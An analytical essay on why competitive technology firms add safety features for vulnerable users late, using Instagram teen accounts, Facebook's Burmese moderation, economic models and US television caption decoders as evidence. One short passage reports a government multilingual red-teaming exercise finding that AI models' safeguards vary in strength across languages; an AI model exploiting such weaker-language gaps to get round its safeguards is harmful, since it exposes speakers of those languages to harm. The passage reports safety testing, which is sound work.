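# Why Vulnerable User Groups Get Safety Features Late in Competitive Technology Markets

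## Which groups are protected late, and how to measure the delay

Instagram, now owned by Meta, opened to the public on 6 October 2010. Almost fourteen years later, Meta announced in *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024) that it would automatically place teenagers in private accounts that strangers cannot message. Teenagers had been using Instagram all along, and by 2013 users who knew where to find the setting could already make their accounts private.

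Similar delays recur in other technology markets. Deaf viewers had television sets long before the sets had built-in caption decoders, and people in suicidal crisis were using chatbots before the makers had added much to help them. The question is why companies that compete for users so often add such protections after launch, and what makes them act sooner: the threat of lawsuits, written rules, or large customers who refuse to buy without the protections. A "safety feature" is any design element, setting or restriction meant to reduce harm to users, including access features that disabled users need. A "default" is the setting that applies unless someone changes it.

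### Four groups in a similar position

A vulnerable group is a set of users who face more harm from a product than the typical user does, or who cannot use it safely without a special feature. Children and people in crisis mostly fit the first half of that definition. *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), by lawyers for school districts that are suing Meta and other companies, quotes an internal Meta presentation that put the prevalence of bullying, of suicide and self-injury content, and of incitement to violence at more than twice as high for teenagers as for the average user. Disabled users and speakers of smaller languages mostly fit the second half. A blind person cannot heed a warning that appears only as an image, and someone who reads only Amharic cannot use a reporting menu in English. Facebook's interface is available in 112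 languages, including Amharic, but Instagram, which has the same owner, supports only 33 languages and does not include Amharic.

It makes sense to study the four groups together because companies have similar financial incentives toward each. Each group needs work that the typical user would never notice, and most of the harm falls on the group's members and their families, so a company has little financial reason to delay a launch to protect them.

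The groups also differ in important ways, including size. There are many disabled people in total, but any single feature helps few of them. Captions, for example, do nothing for a blind viewer. Any user may temporarily be in crisis, so this group is hard to count and hard to recognise in advance.

The groups differ more sharply in buying power. Speakers of a small language in a poor country bring in little advertising revenue, so a company loses almost no money by neglecting them. Teenagers are nearly the opposite case. The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta’s Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm* (2025), a campaign group's press release, quotes an internal document from 2024: "Acquiring new teen users is mission critical to the success of Instagram." A company may therefore leave a group unprotected either because it earns little from that group or because it earns a great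 deal. Captions and translated menus let more people use a product, whereas the private accounts and time limits meant to protect teenagers reduce contact and use, and some teenagers will object to them.

Finally, someone has to complain. Disabled people have their own long-standing organisations. Children rely on parents, schools and public officials. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) concerns a suit by the attorneys general of 29 states, and the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order* let a Kentucky school district pursue negligence and nuisance claims against four social media companies. For people in crisis, the complainant is often a bereaved family. Speakers of smaller languages may live thousands of miles from the courts and legislators that the company answers to.

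### Four dates

The protection lag (t₃ − t₀) is the time from a product's launch (t₀) to the date when a protection is on by default for the group that needs it (t₃). Measuring parts of the delay requires two other dates: the firm's first internal evidence of harm (t₁) and the first optional feature (t₂). The interval t₃ − t₁ measures how long the firm had evidence of harm before it changed the default, and t₃ − t₂ measures how long a remedy existed but users had to find it themselves.

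The delay is counted until a protection becomes the default because few people change their settings. According to the districts' *Corrected Omnibus Opposition*, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being testified that most users leave the defaults alone until they reach a crisis. The lawyers also cite an internal figure that 0.08% of young users had turned on a tool to limit comments and messages from strangers. When Meta tested private accounts as the default at sign-up, eight in ten young people accepted them, according to the company's *Giving Young People a Safer, More Private Experience on Instagram* (2021). Meta also reports that 97% of Teen Accounts users aged 13 to 15 have stayed within the restrictions, but this is weaker evidence because users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

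The measured delay for Instagram also depends heavily on which dates are chosen. A privacy guide on a Scottish schools website, *Instagram* (2013), explains that anyone could view a profile by default but that its owner could make it private, so t₂ is 2013 at the latest. For t₁, the districts' lawyers cite an August 2018 email in which a senior Meta executive told the head of Instagram how strangers found and messaged girls. The end date has at least three candidates. In July 2021 Meta made private accounts the default for new users under 16. In September 2024 it began moving existing teenagers into Teen Accounts, and in June 2025 it finished extending these accounts to every country where Instagram operates.

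| Counting from | To July 2021 | To September 2024 | To June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, October 2010 | 10 years 9 months | 13 years 11 months | 14 years 8 months |
| Optional private setting, 2013 at the latest | about 8 years | about 11 years | about 12 years |
| Executive's email, August 2018 | 2 years 11 months | 6 years 1 month | 6 years 10 months |

A defender of Meta can therefore claim a delay of under three years, while a critic can claim nearly fifteen. The Tech Oversight Project counts seven years, from 2017, when it says Meta had identified dangers to minors, to 2024. Its count leaves out the 2021 change.

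Specifying the group resolves part of the disagreement. A 14-year-old who joined Instagram in August 2021 got a private account by default. Those of the same age who already had public accounts got only a notification about the benefits of a private one, and the default did not reach that group until Meta introduced Teen Accounts in 2024. Even then, Meta applied the private setting to everyone under 16, but to 16- and 17-year-olds only when they signed up. A lag is therefore specific to a product and a group, so one product can have several lags.

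Other difficulties are harder to remove. The same former head of safety testified that the 2021 change was not a true default, because new users saw a screen offering a public or a private account with the private option preselected. The launch date is also ambiguous, because products change. Instagram added Reels, its short-video feature, in August 2020, and the districts' lawyers argue that it showed young teenagers' videos to large audiences of adult strangers. The delay in addressing that risk should arguably be measured from 2020.

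The date of first evidence is the least reliable of the four. Outsiders usually learn it only when a lawsuit forces a company to hand over its files, and even then they may miss an earlier email. The date also depends on whether anyone inside the company looked for harm. A firm that studies harm to its users early will have an early t₁, so it may appear slower to act than a firm that commissions no research.

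### Liability, standards and procurement

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. The cases that matter most here usually claim a design defect, which is a flaw in a product's design rather than in its manufacture or in content that users posted. American courts commonly apply one of two tests. A design is defective under the first test if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and under the second if its risks outweigh its benefits, given the safer designs that were available. Courts disagree on whether either test suits an app. The law firm Benesch describes a judge who rejected product liability claims against social media companies on this ground but allowed negligence claims, which depend on whether the company took reasonable care. A Los Angeles jury has since found Meta and YouTube liable for designing services that harmed a young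 woman by addicting her. The trial judge let that verdict stand in June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). A month later, both companies were appealing the $6 million award, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

The focus on design owes much to Section 230, a provision of a 1996 US law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. For years this immunity defeated most suits over harm on social media. Davidson and Brito (2026), who practise at a firm that represents plaintiffs, write in *Product Liability and Safety* that many recent rulings have narrowed the immunity where a claim targets a platform's design. An early example is Lemmon v. Snap, in which a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter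 that displayed a user's driving speed. In April 2026 the highest court of Massachusetts rejected Meta's Section 230 defence against claims about Instagram's design, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. The immunity still has force. In the suit by the 29 states, the US District Court for the Northern District of California limited the claims of unfair design to filters that alter a user's appearance, features that restrict time on the platform, and the option of holding multiple accounts. Account privacy is not on that list, so a company can face a lawsuit over one missing protection but not over another in the same app.

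Many suits end in a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as an order and can enforce. The company usually admits nothing, and the plaintiffs can obtain product changes as well as money. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that Meta admitted no wrongdoing in its August 2026 settlement and agreed to pay up to about $17 billion and change its products. Jackson also notes that the agreement ended the prospect of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testifying under cross-examination in the case. A settlement can protect users sooner than a trial would, but it leaves the disputed facts about the delay unresolved.

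A standard is a written requirement for a product's design or testing, either voluntary or set by law. It applies before anyone is hurt, and no victim has to prove what caused an injury. Its weakness is that it may not cover a given product. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires the services it covers to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Meta had not met those requirements, but left for trial whether Meta had to meet them.

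Procurement is purchasing by governments, schools and other large buyers, who can make a feature a condition of sale. They need no evidence of harm or new law to do this, and a supplier that ignores the condition loses the contract at once. But procurement only works when someone is buying the product. A school district can refuse software that blind pupils cannot use, but nobody buys Instagram on behalf of teenagers. Nearly all of Meta's revenue in 2024 came from advertisers, who have no comparable reason to insist on private accounts.

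### Four tests of cause

When a protection appears, several parties tend to claim credit. Timing is the easiest evidence to gather about what caused it, but also the easiest to misread. Instagram introduced its 2021 defaults while under pressure from lawmakers, regulators, parents and child-safety advocates, according to NPR's *Instagram Debuts New Safety Settings For Teenagers* (2021). It announced Teen Accounts while dozens of US states were suing Meta, as ABC News' *Instagram makes teen accounts private as pressure mounts on the app* noted. The same day, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, issued *Our statement in response to Meta's announcement to introduce teen accounts* (2024), which presented the change as following its own engagement with Instagram and cited its Children's Code. Because all of these pressures preceded the feature, we can't tell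 from timing alone which of them led to it. We can only rule out causes that came too late.

Where a company offers a protection is better evidence of why it did so. If it offers the protection only where a rule requires it, the rule is the likely reason. In 2021 Meta set the private default at under 16 generally and at under 18 "in certain countries". The difference suggests a local cause, although the company did not name the countries or explain the choice. A worldwide launch is harder to interpret, because it may mean that no single country's rule mattered, or that one strict rule mattered so much that the company found it cheaper to build a single version for everyone.

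A rarer chance to test whether a rule caused a feature comes when a court strikes down the rule or a legislature repeals it. If the company then removes the feature, the rule was keeping it in place. But the rule may still have caused a feature that survives, since the company has already paid to build it and would have to explain its removal. According to the districts' lawyers, leaders at Meta regarded some safety features as a "one-way door" because the company could not withdraw them after launch without looking bad. The lawyers say that for this reason a team could not even test a default version of Take a Break, a reminder to stop scrolling.

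The firm's own documents are the most direct evidence of its reasons, but they need the most careful handling. One Meta employee dismissed the 2021 default as being "about looking good to regulators". Yet when several teams recommended private accounts by default in August 2020, they listed teenagers' safety alongside the expectations of teenagers, parents and regulators. One employee's complaint does not establish which reason moved the executives. The selection of documents is also partisan, and a Meta spokesperson told Scripps News that the allegations "rely on cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". A document deserves the most weight when it predates the decision, comes from someone who helped make it, and fits the evidence from timing and geography.

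### The selection problem

None of this shows how common delay is. People have no reason to sue over a protection that arrives on time, and few researchers study injuries that were prevented, so the known cases can greatly overstate how often protections are late. Suppose companies introduce 100 protections, 80 on time and 20 late, and lawyers or scholars examine half of the late ones but only 5% of the others. The known cases would then include 10 late protections and 4 on-time ones, making the apparent rate of delay 71% when the true rate is 20%.

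Famous cases probably overstate how often delays occur. They are better evidence of how delays end, although they overrepresent endings that involved lawyers. A company that corrected a default because an engineer raised the problem in a meeting would leave little trace.

Averaging only completed lags creates a bias in the other direction, toward understating the delay, because it leaves out protections that have never arrived. The groups with the fewest advocates are the most likely to still be waiting. Few well-known lawsuits concern safety features in smaller languages, but that is poor evidence that those features came promptly.

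Comparisons that include protections already in place can reduce the problem. One such comparison covers every service that falls under a given rule, whether or not it became notorious. Another covers products within one company. Fortune (2024), drawing on a complaint in New Mexico, describes an internal Meta review of child safety from July 2020 which confirmed that some safeguards on Facebook were missing from Instagram. Meta had already built those safeguards for Facebook, so lack of technical knowledge is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

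## Why a firm may find it profitable to protect users after launch

A firm may leave out a protection it knows how to build. Meta, for example, did not use some of the safeguards it had already built for Facebook on Instagram. Economists worked out much of the reasoning behind this choice before social media existed, in studies of monopolies and radio stations.

### Buyers who would stay anyway, and groups too small to serve

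In 1975 the economist Michael Spence analysed a monopoly that sets both the price and the quality of its product. Such a firm focuses mainly on the marginal buyer, who would leave if the product became slightly worse or more expensive. The other buyers would stay, and the price does not reflect how much they value an improvement. For a given volume of sales, the firm therefore supplies too little quality whenever the average buyer values an improvement more than the marginal buyer does.

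Suppose 100 people buy a product, and a safety improvement would cost $3 per buyer. Ten are parents who value the improvement at $30 each, while the other 90, including the marginal buyer, value it at $1 each. The average value is $3.90, so the improvement is worth more than it costs. But the firm can raise its price by only $1 without losing customers, so it would earn $2 less on every sale.

The size of this problem depends on whether members of the vulnerable group are marginal buyers, meaning people who would buy the product only if it had the feature. If a deaf person won't buy a television without captions, adding them wins the manufacturer a sale. A teenager whose friends are all on Instagram will probably stay whether or not the app becomes safer. If enough people need an access feature, it should therefore be more attractive to a firm than a restriction that protects existing users.

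Products for small groups often attract too few customers to cover their fixed costs. Waldfogel (1999), in *Preference Externalities*, studied this problem in 246 US radio markets. A station costs the same to run however many people listen, so it needs a minimum audience to survive. The number of stations aimed at Black listeners rose with a city's Black population, but it did not rise with the white population and may even have fallen. Listeners benefited from living near people who shared their tastes and gained little or nothing from living near others. Waldfogel suggests that the same problem affects medicines, since a treatment for a disease as rare as Tay-Sachs may never repay the cost of developing it.

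A small group may get fewer products without any unfairness, because the same fixed cost then serves fewer people. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, therefore looked at how many more people each additional product would serve. In their example, 1,000 people share one taste and 500 share another. Each product costs 100 to supply, and each customer pays 1. The first product attracts a quarter of its group, each later product adds half as many customers as the one before, and firms split the revenue equally. The larger group gets four products and the smaller group gets one. The fourth product for the larger group adds only 31 customers. A second product for the smaller group would add about 62, but no firm could supply it at a profit.

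Berry and his co-authors applied this reasoning to American radio in 2005. They estimated that the market behaved as if a white listener counted two to three times as much as a Black listener, and a non-Hispanic listener 1.5 to 2 times as much as a Hispanic one. They explained these gaps by fixed costs and different tastes, without assuming hostility towards any group. Radio differs from safety features because a new station can enter the market to serve neglected listeners, while only Instagram's owner can change Instagram's defaults.

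### Users who do not pay and harm they cannot see

On many digital services, the paying customers are advertisers rather than users. O’Grady and Scott Morton (2025), in *Digital Platform Safety and the Problem of Variable Costs*, point out that users exchange their attention and personal data for a free service, and may not realise that they have given anything up. They are then less likely to demand better quality. Advertisers mostly want users to see more advertisements, so the platform earns more when people stay longer, including people who are harmed by doing so.

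Users also have trouble judging the harm. As O'Grady and Scott Morton explain, nobody can experience the same service with different moderation or fewer advertisements. Someone whose mental health gets worse cannot easily tell whether the app's design contributed. This is even harder with a new product, because neither users nor regulators have earlier experience to compare it with. A firm loses few sales over harm that users do not notice or do not connect with the product.

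O'Grady and Scott Morton emphasise the difference between fixed and variable costs. The cost of new software is fixed, so a large platform can spread it over billions of users, whereas the cost of human moderators and fact-checkers grows with the number of users. They argue that dominant platforms therefore avoid variable costs and try to steer regulators towards automated solutions. This helps explain why platforms employ few human moderators, but not why private accounts for teenagers came so late. Making accounts private by default mainly requires software, so platforms were more likely deterred by the prospect of less contact between users and less use of the platform.

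### The value of launching first

Many digital products become more useful as more people join them, so a firm that launches first can build a lead that later entrants find hard to close. Delaying launch to finish a protection can therefore cost a firm a lot, even if the protection itself is cheap. Serving another user costs a platform almost nothing, so when it loses a user to a rival, nearly all the lost advertising revenue would have been profit.

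Building a protection before launch can delay the product and the revenue it brings in. After launch, engineers can work on the protection while the product earns money. A firm may therefore prefer a retrofit, a feature added after launch, even when it costs more to build. The firm could also launch on time for everyone else and keep the vulnerable group out until the protection is ready, but it would lose that group's revenue in the meantime and, in the case of children, need a reliable way to check ages.

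### A two-period example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a vulnerable group has n = 2 million members and the product will be on the market for two periods of equal length. In each period, protection prevents h = $60 of harm per member. It also earns the firm an extra v = $1 per member from people who value the feature, but reduces revenue by r = $4 per member because members use the product less.

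The firm does not bear all the harm. The share that returns to it through lost sales, fines or damages is λ, a number between 0 and 1. In each period with protection, the firm's gain is

n(λh + v − r) = 2 million × ($60λ + $1 − $4) = $120 million × λ − $6 million.

Building the protection before launch costs $10 million, plus a $40 million cost of delay. A retrofit at the start of the second period costs $15 million. Ignoring discounting, the firm compares three options:

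| Choice | Periods protected | Profit compared with never protecting |
|---|---|---|
| Never protect | 0 | $0 |
| Retrofit | 1 | $120m × λ − $21m |
| Protect at launch | 2 | $240m × λ − $62m |

A retrofit is better for the firm than doing nothing when 120λ exceeds 21, which means λ is above 0.175. Protecting at launch is better than a retrofit when 240λ − 62 exceeds 120λ − 21, which means λ is above 41/120, or about 0.34. The firm therefore never protects the group if it pays less than 17.5% of the harm, retrofits if it pays between 17.5% and about 34%, and protects at launch if it pays more.

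At λ = 0.25, for instance, the retrofit earns the firm $9 million, while protecting at launch would lose it $2 million. The group suffers $120 million of preventable harm in the first period. If the firm had to count all the harm (λ = 1), protecting at launch would be worth $178 million and a retrofit $99 million. Waiting therefore makes the firm $11 million better off but leaves everyone combined, including the firm, $79 million worse off.

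Writing B for the cost of building before launch, D for the cost of delay and F for the cost of a retrofit gives general formulas for the two thresholds:

- Retrofit rather than never protect: λ > (r − v)/h + F/(nh)
- Protect at launch rather than retrofit: λ > (r − v)/h + (B + D − F)/(nh)

The firm prefers a retrofit over some range of λ only if B + D is greater than 2F. Here B + D is $50 million and 2F is $30 million, so the range would disappear if the cost of delay fell below $20 million. The next table changes one term at a time and holds the others fixed.

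| Change | Retrofit becomes worthwhile at | Protection at launch becomes best at |
|---|---|---|
| None | λ = 0.175 | λ = 0.34 |
| Cost of delay falls from $40m to zero | never the best choice | λ = 0.09 |
| Extra revenue rises from $1 to $9 per member | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.21 |
| Group shrinks from 2 million to 1 million | λ = 0.30 | λ = 0.63 |
| Retrofit cost falls from $15m to $5m | λ = 0.09 | λ = 0.43 |

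Liability raises λ without changing the thresholds. If victims recover their full losses in one case out of five, damages alone bring λ to 0.2, which is enough for a retrofit but not for protection at launch. Damages have less effect on firms too poor to pay them. A standard can reduce what a firm loses by waiting, because its rivals must wait too. A law that forbids the sale of unprotected products goes further, leaving protection at launch as the only legal option.

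Procurement raises v because a large buyer will pay for the feature. If λ is zero, the firm protects users at launch only if v reaches $21.50 per member, or $43 million per period for the whole group. A school system might spend that much on software.

A cheaper retrofit lets the firm protect the group at a lower λ, but it also makes waiting more attractive, so the threshold for protection at launch rises from 0.34 to 0.43. Software is usually easier to change after sale than a toy or a television, which may be one reason software firms launch first and repair later.

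Group size matters because the fixed costs do not shrink with the group. If λ is 0.3 and the harm per member is the same in every group, the firm does not protect a group of fewer than 1 million members, retrofits protection for a group of 1 million to about 2.3 million, and provides protection at launch only for a larger group.

The example leaves out discounting, which would make a retrofit somewhat more attractive because costs paid later count for less. It also leaves out human moderation, which would add a cost per member in every period and so have the same effect as a higher r. More importantly, the example assumes that the firm knows the size of the harm and that someone there does the calculation.

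### When nobody is responsible for the group

For *The Unseen Teen* (2021), Lenhart and Owens, of the research institute Data & Society, interviewed about 25 people who build popular social media and gaming platforms. Lenhart described their method to Fairbrother (2021) on *Safeguarding Podcast*. They held the interviews between April and September 2020 and promised the workers full anonymity. The study concerned users aged 13 to 17, but the interviewers deliberately did not mention teenagers at first, to see whether the workers would. In almost every interview, the workers did not bring them up. When asked directly, they said they didn't really think about teenagers and focused mostly on adults.

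Product teams designed for an imagined average user, and some workers admitted that this user resembled themselves. Large companies employed a few people to think about young users, but Lenhart told Fairbrother that this let everyone else leave the matter to them. These specialists had little power and often joined a project only after the design was complete. An objection at that stage holds up a finished product, so the cost of delay is most visible then.

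Lenhart and Owens also describe "strategic ignorance", in which companies arrange not to know certain things about their users. Some do not collect ages, some let people post more content than anyone could check, and others divide responsibility so that most employees never need to learn about harm. Data & Society's *Strategic Knowledge* (2021) quotes a worker who assumed that the platform had teenage users but said "we don't collect age data about people". Lenhart noted that some platforms cite privacy as their reason for not collecting such data but still use people's behaviour to target advertisements.

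In the terms of the example, a team that never considers teenagers behaves as if h were zero, so it would not protect them even if λ were high. Someone first has to put the harm into the calculation, and the workers said that outsiders often did. One said that "historically the best lever for change has been negative press", and others mentioned tragedies involving children and the public failures of other companies. Reports that ranked a company against its competitors, or named a specific thing to fix, also helped employees who were already arguing for a change.

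The workers were less enthusiastic about existing regulation. According to Lenhart and Owens, one called the US children's privacy law "an abject failure" at changing how companies develop products. Another said that founders avoid regulated fields such as education and health because unregulated markets are easier. A badly designed rule could therefore reduce the number of products made for a group without keeping its members away from products made for adults.

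The study is small, and readers cannot tell which companies the workers came from or how typical they were. It also has no comparison group of companies that protected teenagers early. The interviews are good evidence that many product workers did not have teenagers in mind, but they do not show what senior executives knew. Several teams at Meta recommended private accounts for teenagers during the months of the interviews, so one part of a company can know about a problem in detail while another is unaware of it.

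### Language coverage as evidence on group size

Comparing languages is one way to check the argument about group size, because a firm has to pay for moderators and software in each one. The best-known case is Burmese. Facebook had about 18 million active users in Myanmar in 2018. Reuters reported that August that only two of the people reviewing problematic posts for Facebook in early 2015 spoke Burmese. By mid-2018 an outsourced team of about 60 was reviewing posts from the country, but the army had already driven some 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. O'Grady and Scott Morton cite a *New York Times* report that members of the military had used Facebook to incite the violence. By the end of 2018 Facebook had about 100 reviewers who knew Burmese.

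The size of the group does not explain this delay well. It had 18 million users, nine times as many as the group in the example. Even at $50,000 a year each, 100 reviewers would have cost about 28 cents per user annually. Technical problems may have raised the cost, since much Burmese text used a non-standard encoding that Facebook's software handled badly. But Facebook could have hired people who could read the text without solving that problem.

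A low λ is a more convincing explanation. Victims in Myanmar had little prospect of suing an American company, and Facebook had little revenue there to lose. International publicity then made inaction more damaging to the company, and it expanded its team of reviewers within months.

Documents that former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 provide similar evidence. The *New York Times* reported that Facebook had allotted 87% of its budget for time spent classifying misinformation to the United States and 13% to the rest of the world, although North America had only about 10% of its daily users. Facebook replied that the figures were incomplete because they left out its third-party fact-checkers, most of whom worked outside the United States.

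The split is also by country, so it measures spending on languages only roughly. It follows revenue more closely than it follows the number of users. In the last quarter of 2021, Facebook earned about $61 per user in the United States and Canada and about $5 in the Asia-Pacific region. American journalists and legislators were also the most able to embarrass the company, and the budget figures don't show how much of the split is due to that pressure and how much to revenue.

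Protection also varies by language in AI models. In a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, government testers put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. Both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated grading differed between languages and between types of harm, so some of the measured differences in safeguards may be errors. The exercise did not test why the differences exist. Developers may have spent less on some languages or had less text in them to train on.

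### Monopoly or competition

Economists disagree about whether more competition would make firms protect users sooner. O'Grady and Scott Morton blame monopoly, arguing that a dominant platform can let quality fall because dissatisfied users have nowhere comparable to go. If Coca-Cola announced that it had stopped testing the safety of its drinks, they argue, customers would immediately buy another brand. When Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States, Mark Zuckerberg conceded that more "bad stuff" would appear. O'Grady and Scott Morton attribute Meta's freedom to do this to its market power.

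O'Grady and Scott Morton also reason that if better safety raised profits, the dominant platforms would already have provided it. That is plausible, but it applies equally to a firm with ten rivals, so it cannot show that monopoly is the cause of poor safety. Many manufacturers competed to sell television sets, but competition did not lead them to build in caption decoders. O'Grady and Scott Morton say that competition produces the right quality when consumers can evaluate it, and they doubt that social media users can.

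Monopoly also has two opposite effects in the two-period example. It lowers λ, because harmed users cannot switch to a rival. But it also lowers the cost of delay, because no rival can capture the market while the firm finishes its work. If the cost of delay were $10 million rather than $40 million, the firm would protect users at launch whenever λ exceeded about 0.13. A monopolist could therefore protect users earlier or later than a competitive firm, depending on which effect is larger.

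*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the theoretical work on competition and product safety and finds that competition can either increase or reduce safety. When safety research is a fixed cost paid in advance, more competition reduces each firm's sales and therefore its return on that research. If two firms split the group in the example equally, each has 1 million members and must pay for at least 30% of the harm (λ = 0.30) before a retrofit is worthwhile. Early entry can also give a firm a lasting advantage, which may draw investment away from safety if other spending brings higher returns.

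Competition can make products safer when customers can see how safe each product is and can easily switch between similar ones. Firms then compete for one another's customers by improving safety, and in some models they spend too much on it. In the example with two firms, v would have to rise from $1 to $8.50 per member to bring the retrofit threshold back to 0.175. But Trout also reports that the less consumers can see of a product's safety, the further care falls below the efficient level, and that a firm cares less about its reputation as the number of competitors grows. The evidence from real markets is thin. One study found that more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it.

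Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and proposes a form of compulsory insurance in the article. The article's account of the earlier theory does not depend on that proposal, however, and it fits the two-period example well. Competition helps a vulnerable group mainly when the people choosing the product can see the protection and care about it. Parents comparing car seats may meet that condition, but most adults choosing a social network know little about its defaults for 14-year-olds.

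*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) presents a mathematical model of safety spending in the AI industry. One provider sells access to a language model to several similar firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms then choose their own safety spending and compete for customers. More safety training data makes accidents less likely, with diminishing returns. In the main version of the model, the firms bear the cost of accidents, through fines or damage to their reputation, and the provider bears none directly.

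Tsoy finds that competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants lower accident costs than its rivals. The provider of the model they use may spend too little, because its safety work benefits every firm but it gets only part of that benefit through bargaining. More intense competition can still reduce combined spending, because it cuts the profits that make the investment worthwhile. A legal minimum for safety raises spending if it is above the level the market would otherwise reach, but a very strict one could lead firms to stop using the model or drive the provider out of business.

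Even when firms spend more on safety than the industry would like, users may still not be safe enough. Tsoy's main measure of welfare counts profits and what consumers gain from the products, but not the harm consumers suffer in accidents. Even by that measure, firms overspend only if enough of them sell sufficiently similar products, and two firms are never enough. The model's consumers are all alike, so it has no vulnerable group, and it cannot predict a protection lag because nobody chooses a launch date. It also assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic accidents. It does add the case of a supplier that is not held responsible for harm further down the chain, which is common when one company builds a chatbot on another company's AI model.

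*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) analysed the choices of 338 online participants, who played in pairs as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately, whatever the other player did. From the sixth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental currency.

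A winner who had played Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was highest for a winner who had played Unsafe in every round, and the researchers set this maximum at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs. They had predicted in advance that people would play Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

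The positive findings came from analyses the researchers had not planned. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The odds were about 1.9 times as high when the race was level and the player's own last choice had been Safe. Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often, but this result is less secure than the paper's title suggests. It was statistically significant at the usual threshold only when the researchers accounted for each player's first choice. It also applied to players whose last choice had been Safe. After an Unsafe choice against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

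Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much risk people would have taken without one. Participants also risked only their own money, whereas a firm that launches without a protection places most of the risk on its users. The result does support the narrower point that, if firms respond to each other's shortcuts, one firm's early launch can make others launch early too. In that case, a promise to slow down is easier to keep when it depends on rivals slowing down as well, as some terms of Meta's 2026 settlement do.

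### When waiting is the right choice

Even a firm that paid for all the harm it caused would be sensible to delay some safety features, because the harm may still be unknown at launch. Engineers who guess wrongly can spend money on a danger that never appears and miss one that does. Governments face a similar problem with AI, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm.

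The two-period example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose that λ is 1, but that the $60 harm exists with probability p and is otherwise zero, and that everyone learns which is true by the end of the first period. Protecting at launch is then worth $240 million × p − $62 million on average, if the firm keeps the protection in place afterwards. Waiting, and retrofitting only if the harm turns out to be real, is worth $99 million × p. Waiting is the better choice unless p exceeds about 0.44. A firm that saw a 30% chance of serious harm would therefore do better to launch without the protection, even though it would pay for all the damage.

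This conclusion depends heavily on what people can learn and how. The economist Joshua Gans, whose work Tsoy cites, has argued that faster adoption of AI can be desirable if its harms can be discovered only through use, especially if society can reverse the adoption later. The case is weaker when the harm is irreversible, as with a suicide, when the danger is already known from similar products, or when the firm could have found it by testing. The first users, who may be children, supply the information about harms and usually receive nothing for it.

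A firm that pays for only part of the harm also has too little reason to investigate. With p = 0.3 and λ = 1, learning the truth before launch would be worth up to $23.7 million. With λ = 0.2, it would be worth nothing, because the firm would wait and retrofit even if it knew the harm was real. Early research could also leave the firm worse off by producing documents that plaintiffs later use in court.

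Not knowing about harm can therefore justify, at most, a delay from launch (t₀) until the firm's first evidence of harm (t₁), plus the time needed to build the protection. But a firm has some control over when it gets that evidence. If it never asks users' ages, it can claim for a long time not to know whether any of them are children.

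## Television captions: the 1990 decoder law

Television companies knew that deaf people could not follow the sound, so ignorance of the harm does not explain why captions came late. A working remedy went on sale in the United States in March 1980, but new sets did not have to include it until July 1993. The built-in feature (t₃) therefore came more than 13 years after the first optional one (t₂), and 52 years after commercial television began in 1941. Viewers still had to press a button to see the captions, but they no longer had to buy or connect anything extra, which is as close as captions come to being a default.

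### Why so few people bought a decoder

Closed captions travel as a code hidden in the television signal, and viewers see them only if their equipment can decode it. Earlier "open" captions appeared on every screen, and the commercial networks resisted them because they feared losing hearing viewers. Closed captions removed that objection, but every deaf household now needed a decoder.

*Captioning Is Launched* (Strauss, 2006) draws on sales figures and letters from the time, but it favours the decoder law's supporters because Strauss represented deaf viewers and helped draft the law. The retailer Sears charged $249 for a decoder that connected to an ordinary set, or about $500 for a 19-inch colour set with one built in. The commercial networks ABC and NBC and the public broadcaster PBS agreed to provide a combined 16 to 20 hours of captioned programmes a week. About 30,000 homes had decoders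 by the end of 1980. Sales were originally projected at 100,000 a year, but people bought fewer than 200,000 decoders in the first eight years.

The decoder's price was one obstacle, particularly because unemployment was high among deaf people. Even with a federal subsidy, the 1986 model cost $199.99. The decoder was also hard to connect. In *The Stage Is Set* (2006), Strauss describes a 70-year-old who paid two repairmen $98, but neither could work out how to do it. Many people thought the main problem was that too few programs had captions.

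In 1981 the networks were questioning whether the $1 million a year they spent on captions would ever pay off. By that November people had bought only 40,000 decoders, so captioning cost about $25 a year per decoder. Networks hesitated to caption more programmes until more homes had decoders, and viewers hesitated to buy decoders until more programmes had captions. Economists call this a coordination failure, in which neither side gains unless both act.

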